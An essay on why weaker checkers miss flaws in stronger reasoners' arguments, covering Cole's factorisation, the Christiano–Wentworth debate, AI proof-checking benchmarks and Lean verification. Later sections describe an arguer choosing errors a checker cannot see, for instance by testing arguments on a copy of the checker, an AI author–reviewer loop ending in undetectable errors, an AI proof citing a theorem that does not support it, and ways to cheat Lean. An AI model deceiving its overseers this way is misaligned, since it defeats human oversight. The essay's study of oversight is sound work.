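# Why a Weaker Reasoner Cannot Reliably Find the Flaws in a Stronger One's Arguments

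## Why finding a flaw is harder than confirming one

People often have to judge an argument by someone who reasons better than they do. For example, a juror weighs an expert witness's testimony, or a manager approves code that an AI system wrote and nobody on the team could have written. The people judging cannot redo the work because they lack the ability, so they usually read the argument and look for a mistake. This is unreliable because a reader who would see at once that a step is wrong if somebody pointed to it may read the same argument ten times alone without noticing the error.

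The *arguer* is the more capable party, who produces the argument, and the *checker* is the less capable party, who must decide whether to accept it. An argument is *correct* if every step in it holds. It is *flawed* if its conclusion depends on a step that fails, and that step is the *flaw*. A flawed argument may still have a true conclusion.

A checker's *miss rate* is the probability that it accepts an argument, given that the argument is flawed. Its *false-alarm rate* is the probability that it rejects an argument, given that the argument is correct. A checker can get a miss rate of zero by rejecting every argument, or a false-alarm rate of zero by accepting every argument. We therefore learn little from hearing that a reviewer catches every error unless we also know how many correct arguments the reviewer rejects.

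Knowing that an argument has a flaw is also different from knowing where the flaw is. Consider the familiar false proof that 2 equals 1. If *a* = *b*, then multiplying both sides by *a* gives *a*² = *ab*. Subtracting *b*² from both sides and factoring gives (*a* − *b*)(*a* + *b*) = *b*(*a* − *b*). Cancelling (*a* − *b*) leaves *a* + *b* = *b*, which becomes 2 = 1 when both letters stand for 1. Anyone can *detect* that some step is wrong, because the conclusion is false. To *locate* the flaw, the reader has to identify the wrong step, which is the cancelling, because *a* − *b* is zero and dividing by zero is not allowed. Detection is easy here only because the reader already knows that 2 is not 1. A checker with no independent way to judge the conclusion cannot detect a flaw this way.

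### Certificates and searches

Computer scientists have a precise account of answers that are hard to find but easy to confirm. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions in which every "yes" has a *certificate*, a piece of information that lets a checker confirm the answer quickly. ("Quickly" means that the certificate's length and the time needed to check it grow no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.) Whether a sudoku has a solution is a question of this kind, and the filled-in grid is the certificate. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, uses sudoku as one example of the gap between solving and checking, because the solver tries many candidates against the constraints, while checking a finished grid is trivial. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, points out that if someone multiplies two 1000-digit primes and hands over the product,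 confirming the two primes takes a split second, but recovering them is practically impossible. Most computer scientists believe that NP contains questions for which no method finds the answers quickly. Nobody has proved this conjecture, which is written P ≠ NP.

The definition guarantees a certificate only for a "yes" answer. When the question is whether an argument contains a flaw, the natural certificate for "yes" is the faulty step together with the reason it fails. No single step can certify a "no", because that answer is a claim about every step in the argument.

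Suppose an argument has 400 steps, one of which is flawed, and the checker will recognise the flaw on reaching it. If somebody names the step, the checker examines only that one. If nobody does, a checker who reads in order examines about 200 steps on average before finding it. To become confident that a correct argument of the same length has no flaw, the checker must examine all 400 steps without a lapse. When the arguer is more capable than the checker, the task may be harder still, because the checker may reach the flawed step and not recognise the flaw.

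Jan Leike, an AI alignment researcher, gives an example from programming in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, an interview about how people might supervise AI systems that write entire code bases. Such code may contain many subtle bugs, and people are poor at finding them all. But if a second system points out a possible bug, deciding whether it is one is much easier than finding it would have been.

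Usually the stronger party argues and the weaker party looks for mistakes. This gives the weaker party the harder task, because ability matters most in searching. An arguer who put a flaw there on purpose already knows where it is.

### A factor that everyone knew existed

A number can be proved composite without anyone finding its factors, which makes it an unusually clear case of detecting a flaw without locating it. In 1644 the French priest Marin Mersenne claimed that 2ⁿ − 1 is prime for eleven exponents *n* up to 257, including 67, and for no others in that range. The obvious way to refute him on 67 was to find a factor of 2⁶⁷ − 1, which is 147,573,952,589,676,412,927.

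The French mathematician Édouard Lucas refuted him without one. Conrad (2018), in *The Biggest Known Prime Number*, credits Lucas with proving in 1876 that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is composite, that is, a product of smaller numbers, and explains the kind of test involved. Lucas had a weaker version of what is now the Lucas–Lehmer test, which a small case illustrates. To find out whether 2¹¹ − 1 = 2047 is prime, start with 4. Square it, subtract 2, keep only the remainder on division by 2047, and repeat until there are ten numbers in the sequence:

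4, 14, 194, 788, 701, 119, 1877, 240, 282, 1736.

The Lucas–Lehmer test determines whether 2ᵖ − 1 is prime when *p* is an odd prime. It starts a sequence at 4 and produces each new term by squaring the previous one, subtracting 2, and taking the remainder after division by 2ᵖ − 1. The term in position *p* − 1 is zero exactly when 2ᵖ − 1 is prime. For *p* = 11, the tenth term is 1736, so 2047 is composite. Its factors, 23 and 89, don't appear anywhere in the calculation, so someone who has carried it out knows that a factor exists but not what it is.

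For 2⁶⁷ − 1 this state of affairs lasted twenty-seven years. The American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole ended it, and his own account, Cole (1903), in *On the Factoring of Large Numbers*, gives a fair idea of what the search involved. Lucas's method, he wrote, "does not furnish the means of actually finding the factors". Cole knew that any factor had to leave certain remainders on division by 536, which let him skip most candidates, and he sifted the natural numbers up to sixteen million in this way. He found nothing. (The smaller factor turned out to be nearly 194 million.) He then tried to write the number as a difference of two squares, since *s*² − *t*² equals (*s* − *t*)(*s* + *t*) and so yields a factorisation at once. Further conditions on remainders forced *s* to have the form 1,323,536,760*x* + 1,160,932,384, and more sifting left *x* = 287. This gave him

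2⁶⁷ − 1 = 381,015,982,504² − 380,822,274,783² = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287.

Conrad repeats, with a question mark, the story that Cole said the work took him three years of Sundays. According to PrimePages' *193707721*, Cole silently worked out 2⁶⁷ − 1 on one board at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, multiplied the two primes on another, and received a standing ovation. Even if the story is embellished, everyone in the room could have confirmed in a few minutes, by long multiplication, a factorisation that no one else had found since 1876. Conrad reports a similar gap for 2²⁵⁷ − 1, also on Mersenne's list, which the American mathematician D. H. Lehmer showed to be composite in 1927 but which was not completely factorised until 1980.

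Lucas also claimed in 1891 that 2⁸⁹ − 1 is composite, but R. E. Powers proved in 1911 that it is prime. Between those dates, Cole reported the two claims together, as what Lucas's calculations "indicate". To tell the correct claim from the false one, a reader in 1903 had to redo a long computation or, like Cole, find the factors. When a flaw is detected but not located, a checker must trust the detection or repeat it. Once somebody names the factors, a schoolchild can confirm them, and the finder's reputation no longer matters.

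### When checking is easier than producing

Cole's multiplication was easy to check for three reasons, but in most arguments that people care about, some of these reasons hold without the others.

1. **There was a short certificate, and the checker had it.** Two numbers with 21 digits between them settled the question. Lucas's calculation settled it as well, but to confirm his work a reader had to go through all of it.
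2. **The steps were explicit.** Every digit of the multiplication stood on the board, and so did the rule that led from one line to the next. An argument that relies on an unstated assumption, or on a goal that nobody has spelled out, contains steps at which the checker cannot look.
3. **The checker was competent at each step.** Cole's audience could multiply. They did not need to know anything about remainders or differences of squares, which had done the work of finding the factors.

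If all three conditions hold, checking takes little more than patience, and a checker can verify the work of a far more able arguer. The conditions are demanding, however. The first is less strict if the checker can question the arguer, as in interactive proofs in computer science, but a checker who doesn't meet the third may read a faulty step carefully and still approve it.

### How often the conditions hold

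Two AI alignment researchers, Paul Christiano and John Wentworth, have argued for years over how often an answer is much easier to check than to find, as with the factorization on Cole's blackboard. In practice, they disagree about whether people can safely delegate research to AI systems more capable than themselves, but they also disagree about how easily people can check papers, software and household appliances.

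In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth first argues that the common belief that checking is easier than producing comes from a biased sample. People who have thought about NP draw this conclusion, but NP is by definition the class of questions whose answers are easy to check, so they can infer only that checking is easier than producing when checking is easy. His counterexample is the halting problem. Writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, but no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will stop.

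The example is weaker than it looks, as commenters on the post pointed out. One observed that in the theory of NP, "verify" means checking a proof that accompanies the answer, and Wentworth's program comes without one. Christiano replied that if he asked for a program that halts and got one he couldn't understand, he would send it back and ask for another. He compared this to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Anybody can make a twelve-inch pile, and someone who brings one of 6.0000001 inches can make it taller.

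Sending an argument back is a good policy for a checker who knows that it is unclear, although the checker will also send back some correct arguments from a stronger arguer. More seriously, the policy does not help a checker who wrongly believes that an argument is clear. Wentworth pressed this point, arguing that checking is hard because an adversary can search all possible submissions for the one that will fool this particular checker. He thinks everyday experience misleads here because people can miss things without serious harm. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing it only because reviewers do not have to catch every error, and if a missed error carried the death penalty, almost nobody would feel competent to review.

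Christiano answered that on those terms nobody would feel competent to write papers either. His best example is probably computer security. He agreed that it is extremely hard to tell whether code has a security hole, because an attacker can hide one weakness in one place while the defender has to watch the whole system. But he argued that a correct claim that a particular hole exists is quite easy to confirm in practice. He asked Wentworth for a real vulnerability that remained hard to confirm after someone had pointed it out. The nearest candidates he knew of were entries to the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers write innocent-looking code that secretly misbehaves, and he reported that laypeople could recognise those fairly quickly once shown the trick.

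Wentworth replied that if such cases were common, people would mostly fail to notice them, so not having seen them is weak evidence that they are rare. As indirect evidence, he argued that juries are unreliable even when one lawyer can point out the hole in the other's case. Another commenter doubted this, since juries may misunderstand or ignore the legal standard. Christiano's response to the first point seems to me the stronger one, because it proposes a test. He suggests looking for flaws that take one hour to confirm after someone has named them, then ten hours, then a hundred, in fields where the truth eventually comes out. Software is one such field, since a person who can't convince others by explaining a flaw can carry out the attack.

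In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth claims that if he researched almost any object in his house in depth, he would find it was bad in ways he had not noticed and would gladly have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have no reason to fix flaws that buyers cannot see. His standard example is the single-hose portable air conditioner, which cools its own machinery with air from the room and blows that air outdoors, so warm air leaks in to replace it. A second hose would draw the air from outside instead, and would add about $20 to the cost of a machine priced at $300 to $500.

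Wentworth tested this in an experiment he had announced in *Preregistration* (2022). He recounts in *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* that he predicted a second hose would increase the temperature difference between outdoors and indoors by at least 50%, while Christiano predicted 33 to 43%. He measured an increase of 10% with the fan on low and 19% with it on high, so both predictions were too high. Wentworth then noticed that the room was much cooler than the outdoors even with the machine off, which made the outdoor temperature a poor baseline. Compared with the room's temperature when the machine was off, one hose cooled the room by 2.6°F and two hoses by 5.1°F, roughly the factor of two he had expected. He warned readers to be suspicious of this second analysis because he had not preregistered it. One commenter objected that the single-hose machine had brought the room to a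 comfortable temperature, and that shops sell both kinds to buyers who want different things.

One appliance that Wentworth chose because he already thought it defective is weak evidence that most goods have hidden defects, but it is better evidence of how hard it can be to confirm one. Both men knew exactly which defect was in dispute, and estimating its size still took an experiment, a dispute over the experiment's measure and a fresh analysis. Confirmation was hard because the second condition failed. An air conditioner does not come with a list of steps, and nobody had written down a rule for "good enough for the buyer". A comment under the 2024 post describes the same difficulty with a refrigerator. A shopper who received a supposed mathematical proof that one model best served his long-term values could not check it, because he could not tell whether its assumptions about his values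 were right.

The two positions are closer than they seem, because checking can be easier than producing without being easy. Christiano's case for delegation requires only that checking be easier, and the security example supports that well. But someone checking a stronger arguer's work alone needs checking to be fairly easy, at least for the kind of argument in hand, and it may not be, even where it is easier than producing. Christiano expects people to have help from AI systems, which would search for problems so that the human only has to confirm them. Another commenter pointed out that people can confirm and fix each problem the helper names, but eventually the helper will name no more, and they will have nothing to confirm.

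## Reading a long argument step by step

A checker whose helper has no more problems to name, or who never had a helper, can still read the argument from beginning to end and ask whether each step follows from the ones before it. Mathematicians normally accept one another's results this way, and a good reader can also repair a flawed proof. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn et al., 2026) describes how the mathematician Marc Lackenby used Google DeepMind's system of cooperating AI programs to work on an open question about finite groups. One program wrote a proof and another found a gap in it. Lackenby read the proof and the criticism, admired the strategy and saw how to fill the gap.

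Lackenby knew the field well and had one gap to think about. A checker given a long argument with no gap marked has a harder task, and it gets harder with every page, even if the checker never tires.

### How small error rates add up

Suppose an argument has 100 steps, each step has a 1% chance of being wrong, and errors in different steps are independent. The probability that every step is correct is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 400 steps, it is about 2%. To have a 99% chance that all 100 steps are correct, each step can have only about a 0.01% chance of being wrong.

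The reader's errors compound in the same way. A checker who wrongly objects to one sound step in 100 will reject 63% of correct 100-step arguments. A more lenient checker will reject fewer correct arguments but miss more flaws.

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes an AI system called Danus that builds a proof out of small claims. A separate program must accept each claim before others can rest on it. A five-day run on a combinatorics problem produced 3,157 accepted claims, and the final theorem depends on 499 of them. If one accepted claim in 100 were false, and the errors were independent, the chance that all 499 hold would be about 0.7%. Being 99% sure of the theorem would require an error rate of at most about one in 50,000. Liu acknowledges that the verifier occasionally accepts false claims and gives this as a reason for building a stricter one.

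These figures are too pessimistic for two reasons. Some errors are slips that the author can fix in a line. Errors also tend to cluster, because an author who misunderstands a definition may get twenty steps wrong in one argument and none in the next. For the same average error rate, clustering leaves more arguments entirely correct than the calculation implies.

### Reading it again

The obvious remedy is to read the argument several times or have several people read it. If one reading misses a flaw 30% of the time and readers err independently, two readers will both miss it 9% of the time, and twelve will all miss it about once in two million cases.

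Now suppose that nobody with these readers' training can see 10% of flaws, and that each reader misses 22% of the others. One reader still misses about 30% of flaws. Two readers together miss 14%, and twelve miss 10%, as would a thousand. Extra readers help only by finding flaws that others could have seen but missed.

AI models show how large the shared part can be. The K2 Team, a group at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gave eleven models 200 mathematics preprints, mostly in numerical analysis. As the team explains in *K2-Horizon* (2026), the preprints contained 717 known issues, most of which came to light because the authors had corrected them in later versions. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, found 77% of the issues and the weakest found 22%. If the eleven had missed issues independently, the expected number that all of them missed would be 0.6. In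 fact they all missed 72. (The team's own model came eighth, so the comparison hardly flatters its authors.)

The team rated 57 of the 72 as minor, 14 as moderate and only one as serious, meaning that no modest repair would save the result. The eleven models together found the other 46 serious issues. However, the team counted only issues that somebody had already found, and it did not penalise models for reporting issues that were not there, so the false-alarm rate behind the 77% is unknown. GPT-6 Astra listed about 15 issues per paper, while the others listed between two and seven. Astra found every known issue in only 92 of the 200 papers.

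Asking the same reader again may help even less. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a model read AI-written research proofs and listed the errors. One run found 54% of the errors that expert referees had identified, and further runs barely raised that share. Changing how the model read helped more. The paper's method rewrites a proof as short blocks, each with its own premises and conclusion, and checks the blocks one at a time. It found 66% of the errors in one run and 71% after several.

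In one of their examples, a proposition in the solution to an olympiad problem established that a certain set could not contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma used the proposition as though it had established that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. A reader who remembers the proposition only roughly will accept the lemma, but the mismatch is plain when the exact premise appears next to the step that uses it.

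Even so, the method does worse on research papers than on competition problems. In AI-written solutions to competition problems, both the plain reading and the block-by-block reading found about 90% of the faulty steps after eight runs. In full research papers whose authors had later disclosed an error, both found roughly 60% of the disclosed errors. The papers are harder as well as longer, so length may not explain the whole difference. The model, GPT-5.4 mini, was also small.

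### Kempe's map and Hales's spheres

In 1879 the English barrister and mathematician Alfred Kempe published a proof, about eight pages long, that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. William Story, an editor of the journal, read it closely enough to add a note that tidied up some special cases. The proof stood until 1890, when Percy Heawood, a mathematician at Durham, published a map on which Kempe's method fails.

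Kempe started from the fact that every map has a country with at most five neighbours. He set that country aside, coloured the rest with four colours, and put it back. This leaves no colour for the country only if its neighbours already use all four. If it has four neighbours, coloured red, blue, green and yellow in order around it, Kempe began at the red one, followed every red or green country connected to it, and swapped the two colours throughout this chain. If the chain does not reach the green neighbour, red is now free. If it does, the chain separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one, so swapping blue and yellow in the blue neighbour's chain frees blue instead.

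When a region has five neighbours, one colour appears twice among them, and in the difficult case Kempe made two swaps to free that colour. Each swap is safe alone because a chain of other colours keeps it from reaching the rest of the border. But the first swap can break the chain that protects the second. A reader who checks each swap against the original colouring will approve both and miss this dependence.

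Heawood's map, which has 25 countries, is a certificate in the sense of the previous section, since anyone can carry out Kempe's swaps on it and see them fail. Testing the conclusion would not have exposed the flaw, because the conclusion is true, as Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 with the help of a computer. Kempe's argument is only eight pages long, but its readers missed the flaw because it lay between two steps, and a longer argument has more places where this can happen.

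The referees of Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, by contrast, found nothing seriously wrong but could not finish checking it. The conjecture, made in 1611, is that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the usual grocer's stack of oranges. Hales, an American mathematician, announced his proof in 1998, with about 250 pages of text and some three gigabytes of programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to twelve referees led by Gábor Fejes Tóth. In 2003, after more than four years, they reported that they were "99% certain" of the proof but could not certify all the computer calculations and had no energy left to continue. The journal published the paper in 2005.

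The 99% figure was a judgement rather than a calculation from error rates. Hales's programs solved roughly 100,000 optimisation problems. If each could go wrong independently, 99% confidence would require an error rate of about one in ten million, which no reader achieves. The judgement was still reasonable, because one program's solutions tend to be right or wrong together, and a referee who understands the program has done much of the work of checking them all. But more reading of the same kind would not have removed the remaining 1% of doubt, so Hales turned to a machine-checked proof, which he and his collaborators completed in 2014.

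### AI-written proofs in 2026

The flaw in Kempe's proof took eleven years to find. AI systems now write proofs in large numbers, and several groups have compared assessments of these proofs by the systems themselves, their makers and expert referees.

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posted ten questions from their own research and kept the answers encrypted for a short time. They also tried the questions on AI models. According to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, the models wrote confident proofs for all ten, two of which were correct.

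OpenAI ran an unreleased model on the questions and shared its attempts on 14 February 2026. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thought six of the ten had a high chance of being correct. Six days later, OpenAI wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it had at first believed its attempt at problem 2 was likely correct, but now believed it was incorrect because of the organisers' commentary and analysis by other mathematicians. It still thought at least five attempts had a high chance of being correct.

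OpenAI was judging its own product, which gives it a reason to be generous, so its admission of a mistake deserves more trust than its remaining five claims. Liu also reports that about five attempts passed expert review, which gives those claims some outside support. OpenAI had received expert feedback on its attempts and had sometimes used human judgement to pick the best of several, but a wrong proof still got through. It lost confidence in that proof after hearing from people who had already solved the problem.

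*First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes the second round, for which the organisers enforced rules and graded the answers. Four systems attempted ten new problems and produced 39 submissions, since one attempt failed for technical reasons. At least two specialists refereed each submission. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* reports that paid graders met at Harvard for two days to do work that typically takes half a year or more for a mathematical proof. According to the survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026), the referees gave at least one submission one of the two highest grades, "essentially flawless" or "requires minor revisions", on seven of the ten problems.

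Barkallah and colleagues, including Mohammed Abouzaid, who is also an organiser of First Proof, built their test of AI checkers from these referee reports. They dropped every submission from one system, whose proofs contained many errors each, and kept the others only if all the referees agreed that the proof needed major revision or all agreed that it was essentially flawless. This left 13 flawed proofs and three correct ones. That proportion is not the rate at which AI proofs fail, because the selection removed the worst system, every proof that needed only minor repairs and every proof on which the referees disagreed. The 16 proofs are better evidence of how well AI checkers find errors. The referees identified 24 distinct errors in them, and the plain reading found about half.

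On 14 October 2026 the organisers released a third round, with five systems and ten more problems. A wrong proof could score below zero, while a blank page or an openly partial result scored zero, so an arguer gained nothing by bluffing. By the threshold in the organisers' report, ProofCouncil passed nine problems, GPT-6 Astra seven, and the other three systems four, three and none. The survey warns against pooling the second and third rounds because both the problems and the scoring changed. Still, the strongest arguers now produce many correct proofs, so a reader who expects wrong ones will raise more false alarms than before.

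In the same month OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had written after attempting about 4,000 problems. Liu, whose account is second-hand, reports that about half had not been verified at release, and that within days OpenAI had withdrawn three because of a sign error and revised fourteen. Those seventeen are 2.4% of the total, but that figure is not an error rate, because a revision need not mean that the argument was flawed, and flaws in manuscripts nobody has read closely would not have been found yet. Zheng and colleagues note that an AI system can produce a 20-page proof attempt in minutes, while an expert may need days to check it. At three working days each, one expert would take more than eight years to check all 722.

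### What another checking system found

Liu, Z. Chi and P. Nie used AI systems to write a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 55 years. Twelve separate rounds of AI checks, using models including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, found no error in an early draft. Then a checking system called OSVerify, running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, found one and suggested repairs for the three places it affected.

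Another mathematician, Q. Tang, had a similar experience with an AI-assisted proof. OSVerify caught a major error in the first draft after an AI reviewer had examined it. The AI system repaired the proof, three further AI reviews found nothing, and OSVerify then caught a second error that broke the argument again.

OSVerify separates finding errors from confirming them. One program breaks the proof into pieces and proposes as many possible errors as it can, even if some are false alarms. A second program checks each proposed error separately to determine whether it is real and, if so, whether it matters.

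The system also examined eleven OpenAI preprints, each claiming progress on a central problem. It found a nontrivial mistake in every one, which OpenAI's own review had missed and experts confirmed. The main conclusions still held after revision. Liu's table lists the October release as the source of the eleven, so they are probably among the 722, and some of the fourteen revisions may correct these same mistakes.

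Liu is not a neutral witness. Liu lists OSVerify among "our systems" and is an author of the Manin proof, and all the research examples that Liu gives are successes for OSVerify. Nobody outside the project has reported how often it raises false alarms on research papers. Its developers did test it on proofs with known verdicts, and Liu gives the results in the right form, as the share of flawed proofs that each method rejects while rejecting at most 5% of correct ones. Converted to miss rates, the results for one openly available model are:

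| How the model checks | Putnam problems | Other competition problems | First Proof problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading | 100% | 46% | 100% |
| Sixteen readings and a vote | 62% | 31% | 64% |
| OSVerify | 30% | 15% | 42% |
| OSVerify with a specially trained second program | 10% | 17% | 38% |

A miss rate of 100% means that the model could keep its false alarms under the limit only by accepting everything. The developers chose a weak model to imitate a checker facing work beyond its reliable ability, so the last column approximates the situation of someone judging a stronger arguer. A better procedure helps such a checker a lot, but it still accepts more than a third of the flawed research proofs. The First Proof set is small, with 59 flawed proofs and 35 correct ones, so the exact percentages may not hold.

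### Why fluent mistakes are harder to see

Referees read more slowly and suspiciously where an author seems unsure, such as where the author uses a symbol before defining it, misremembers a theorem or writes a muddled paragraph. These cues are useful with human authors because the same lack of understanding tends to cause both the clumsy passage and the faulty step.

Language models break that connection. As the K2 Team observes in *K2-Horizon*, they rarely make surface mistakes, so their arguments often sound plausible even when something fundamental is wrong. Zheng and colleagues noticed early in their project that mathematicians tend to take a well-typeset document for a rigorous one, while AI systems format flawlessly and often reason badly. To counter this, they present their system's output as a working document with notes in the margin. Both groups are describing their experience building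 such systems, and neither measured how much more often human referees miss errors when an argument is polished.

Such a slip can look convincing, as one of Liu's cases shows. An AI system's proof of a result about algebraic groups needed a theorem from a copyrighted book. Its instructions required it to quote in full any outside result it used, which would have meant copying from the book. The system searched the web, found a survey of the book, and cited a theorem there instead. That theorem is on the right subject and refers to the right page of the book, but it does not contain the assertion the proof needed. A referee who looks up the reference and sees the expected topic will probably move on. To notice the gap, the referee would have to compare the theorem word for word with the statement used in the proof.

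Surface details can also lead a reader to reject a sound argument. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) reviews ten proofs that OpenAI announced in August and describes how an earlier audit in the same project reported an error in one of them. The software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped a bar over a symbol, which turned the probability of failing into the probability of succeeding. The objection was right about the garbled formula, and the reviewers withdrew it when they looked at the original page.

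### Errors that no one chose and errors that someone did

The flaws so far, from Kempe's swaps to the misplaced citation, were accidents, so no one placed them with a particular reader in mind. A checker's past miss rate on accidental errors is a fair guide to how often it will miss them in the next argument, if that argument resembles the earlier ones.

A checker's miss rate on accidental errors is a poor guide to its miss rate on errors the arguer selects. Suppose a certain kind of argument can go wrong in 100 ways, and a checker always notices 90 of them and never notices the other ten. If errors arise by accident and all are equally likely, the checker misses 10% of them. An arguer who wants to deceive and knows which ten the checker cannot see will use one of those, and the miss rate becomes 100%. Rereading the argument does not help, and neither does adding a second reader with the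 same training. A more capable arguer is also better able to identify those ten, for instance by testing arguments on a copy of the checker.

Revision can select for errors that reviewers miss, even without any wish to deceive. In the system that Zheng and colleagues built, AI reviewers criticise a draft and an AI author revises it until every reviewer approves. They found that when the author cannot fix a flawed argument, the exchange sometimes ends with an argument whose errors the reviewer can no longer detect. People also find such arguments hard to untangle. The researchers call this "relatively rare" but give no rate. Their system keeps the same reviewers from round to round. In Liu's account of Rethlas, the system that wrote the algebraic-groups proof, a new reviewer judges each draft without seeing how the author arrived at it. This stops the author from wearing one reviewer down,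 but if every new reviewer is a copy of the same model, a draft that exploits a weakness of that model will pass them all. The process does not always end in false agreement. On one difficult problem, three runs of Rethlas produced complete drafts, and the reviewer rejected all three.

The miss rates that researchers have measured on research mathematics are weak evidence about selected errors, which are chosen because no reader of a certain kind would notice them. The K2 Team used mistakes that authors had later corrected, and Barkallah and colleagues used mistakes that authors or referees had reported. Both collections contain only errors that some reader eventually noticed, so they would leave out selected errors, however common those were.

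## Having a machine check the proof

Readers accept a step when it looks right to them, so an arguer can pick errors that they will overlook. A *proof assistant* is a program that accepts a step only if it follows from earlier steps by a fixed rule of logic, however convincing it looks. Many mathematicians now use one called Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura began developing at Microsoft in 2013.

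The arguer first writes a *formal statement*, which is the claim in Lean's language, and then a *formal proof* of that statement in the same language. A small program inside Lean, the *kernel*, checks every step of the proof.

### What the kernel checks

In Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, a number is even if it equals *r* + *r* for some number *r*. To prove the formal statement "if *n* is even, then *n* × *n* is even", an author starts from *n* = *r* + *r* and has to name a number that gives *n* × *n* when added to itself. The author names 2*r*² and derives the equation *n* × *n* = 2*r*² + 2*r*². The kernel checks that each line of the derivation follows by a permitted rule and that the last line is the required equation. An author who named *r*² by mistake would have to derive *n* × *n* = *r*² + *r*², which is false unless *r* is zero, so no chain of permitted rules leads to it.

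People don't write long proofs at this level of detail. They type commands such as "simplify", and other programs, now including AI systems, fill in the small steps. These programs don't have to be reliable, because the kernel checks whatever they produce. De Moura showed this in a talk by asking Lean to prove that the list 1, 2, 3 stays the same when reversed. The automation reduced the problem to proving "False" and got stuck, and Lean rejected the attempt.

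A kernel can be very small. The one in HOL Light, an older proof assistant, is a few hundred lines long and has ten rules. Lean's kernel is several thousand lines long and could not solve a school exercise, yet it can check proofs by a reasoner of any ability. This is the strongest counterexample to the idea that a weaker reasoner can't reliably judge a stronger one.

It can do this because a formal proof meets two of the three conditions that made Cole's multiplication easy to check: every step is explicit, and the kernel can check each one. The proof need not be short, because the kernel applies a rule the same way the millionth time as the first. A person reading one line a second for forty hours a week would need more than two years to read 17 million lines, and would make mistakes along the way.

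The kernel's miss rate is therefore close to zero, but it would reject almost every correct argument as mathematicians normally write it, because they skip steps. A rejection shows that the formal proof is incomplete, not that the argument is flawed. Someone first has to translate the argument into a formal proof, and this used to be very slow. The mathematician Floris van Doorn estimates in Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* that formalising a one-page textbook proof takes days or weeks, even when the library already contains all the concepts.

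The effort was sometimes worthwhile. In 2020 Peter Scholze, a Fields medalist, asked Lean's users to check a theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen, because hardly anyone else knew the field well enough to vouch for it. About six months later, a team led by Johan Commelin had confirmed the part that worried him most.

AI systems have since made translation much less laborious. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) stated the main results of 50 recent papers in Lean in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, and invited others to supply formal proofs. Within seven weeks, outside teams using AI systems had supplied 40. The teams could use the published papers, and nobody standardised their computing budgets or the amount of human help, so the figure does not measure what AI can do alone. But it shows that a checker can now reasonably ask a capable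 arguer for a formal proof.

### Bugs and cheating

Lean has had bugs, and a bug in its kernel could let a false theorem through. To guard against this, programmers have independently written several kernels in different programming languages. Two kernels are unlikely to contain the same programming error, but a mistake in the logical rules they share would affect them all.

A separate problem is that a dishonest arguer may try to cheat the checker. A user recalls in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025) that when somebody proposed a blockchain system for verified Lean proofs, other users immediately found ways to cheat it. A Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean reads it, and these could interfere with what Lean reports. An author can also add the desired conclusion as an *axiom*, which the kernel accepts without proof.

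Careful checkers therefore copy the finished proof into a plain data file that cannot run code, give it to separate kernels, and list every axiom the theorem depends on. An ordinary Lean proof needs at most three standard axioms. A tool called Comparator also checks that the proved theorem is exactly the one the checker asked for.

### Reading the statement

The kernel confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to confirm that the statement means what people think it means. In the best case this takes a few minutes. Hales and his collaborators spent more than a decade on the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture in HOL Light and another proof assistant, Isabelle. Verifying one group of inequalities took about 5,000 hours of processor time. Yet the final theorem is a single sentence: for every packing *V* there is a number *c* such that, for every *r*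 of at least 1, a ball of radius *r* around the origin contains at most π*r*³/√18 + *cr*² points of *V*.

A packing here is a set of points at least 2 apart, which are the centres of non-overlapping spheres of radius 1. A ball of radius *r* has *r*³ times the volume of one such sphere, so dividing the bound by *r*³ shows that the spheres fill at most about π/√18 of the ball, or 74%. The error is *c*/*r*, which vanishes as the ball grows. The grocer's stack fills exactly π/√18 of space, so the sentence expresses the conjecture.

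If the sentence instead began "for every packing *V* and every *r* of at least 1, there is a number *c* such that", the theorem would be trivial, because *c* could be chosen separately for each *r* and made as large as needed. Lean would accept a very short proof, and a reader in a hurry might not notice the difference.

Experts make mistakes of this kind. Browning and colleagues wrote their 50 formal statements by hand over ten months and reviewed each one in depth. They then asked two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol, to look for mismatches between the statements and the papers. These audits found mistakes in 11 of the 50 statements, all of which had passed the human review. For seven other papers, the audits found that the published theorem itself was false because it lacked an assumption. They found no mathematically significant problems in the remaining 32.

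Most of the missing assumptions were trivial. One theorem bounds a probability above by a multiple of log *ℓ*, where *ℓ* is a whole number, but omits the assumption that *ℓ* is at least 2. When *ℓ* is 1, log *ℓ* is zero, so the theorem as printed implies that a positive probability is at most zero. An expert reader supplies the assumption without noticing, but the kernel requires the author to write it down.

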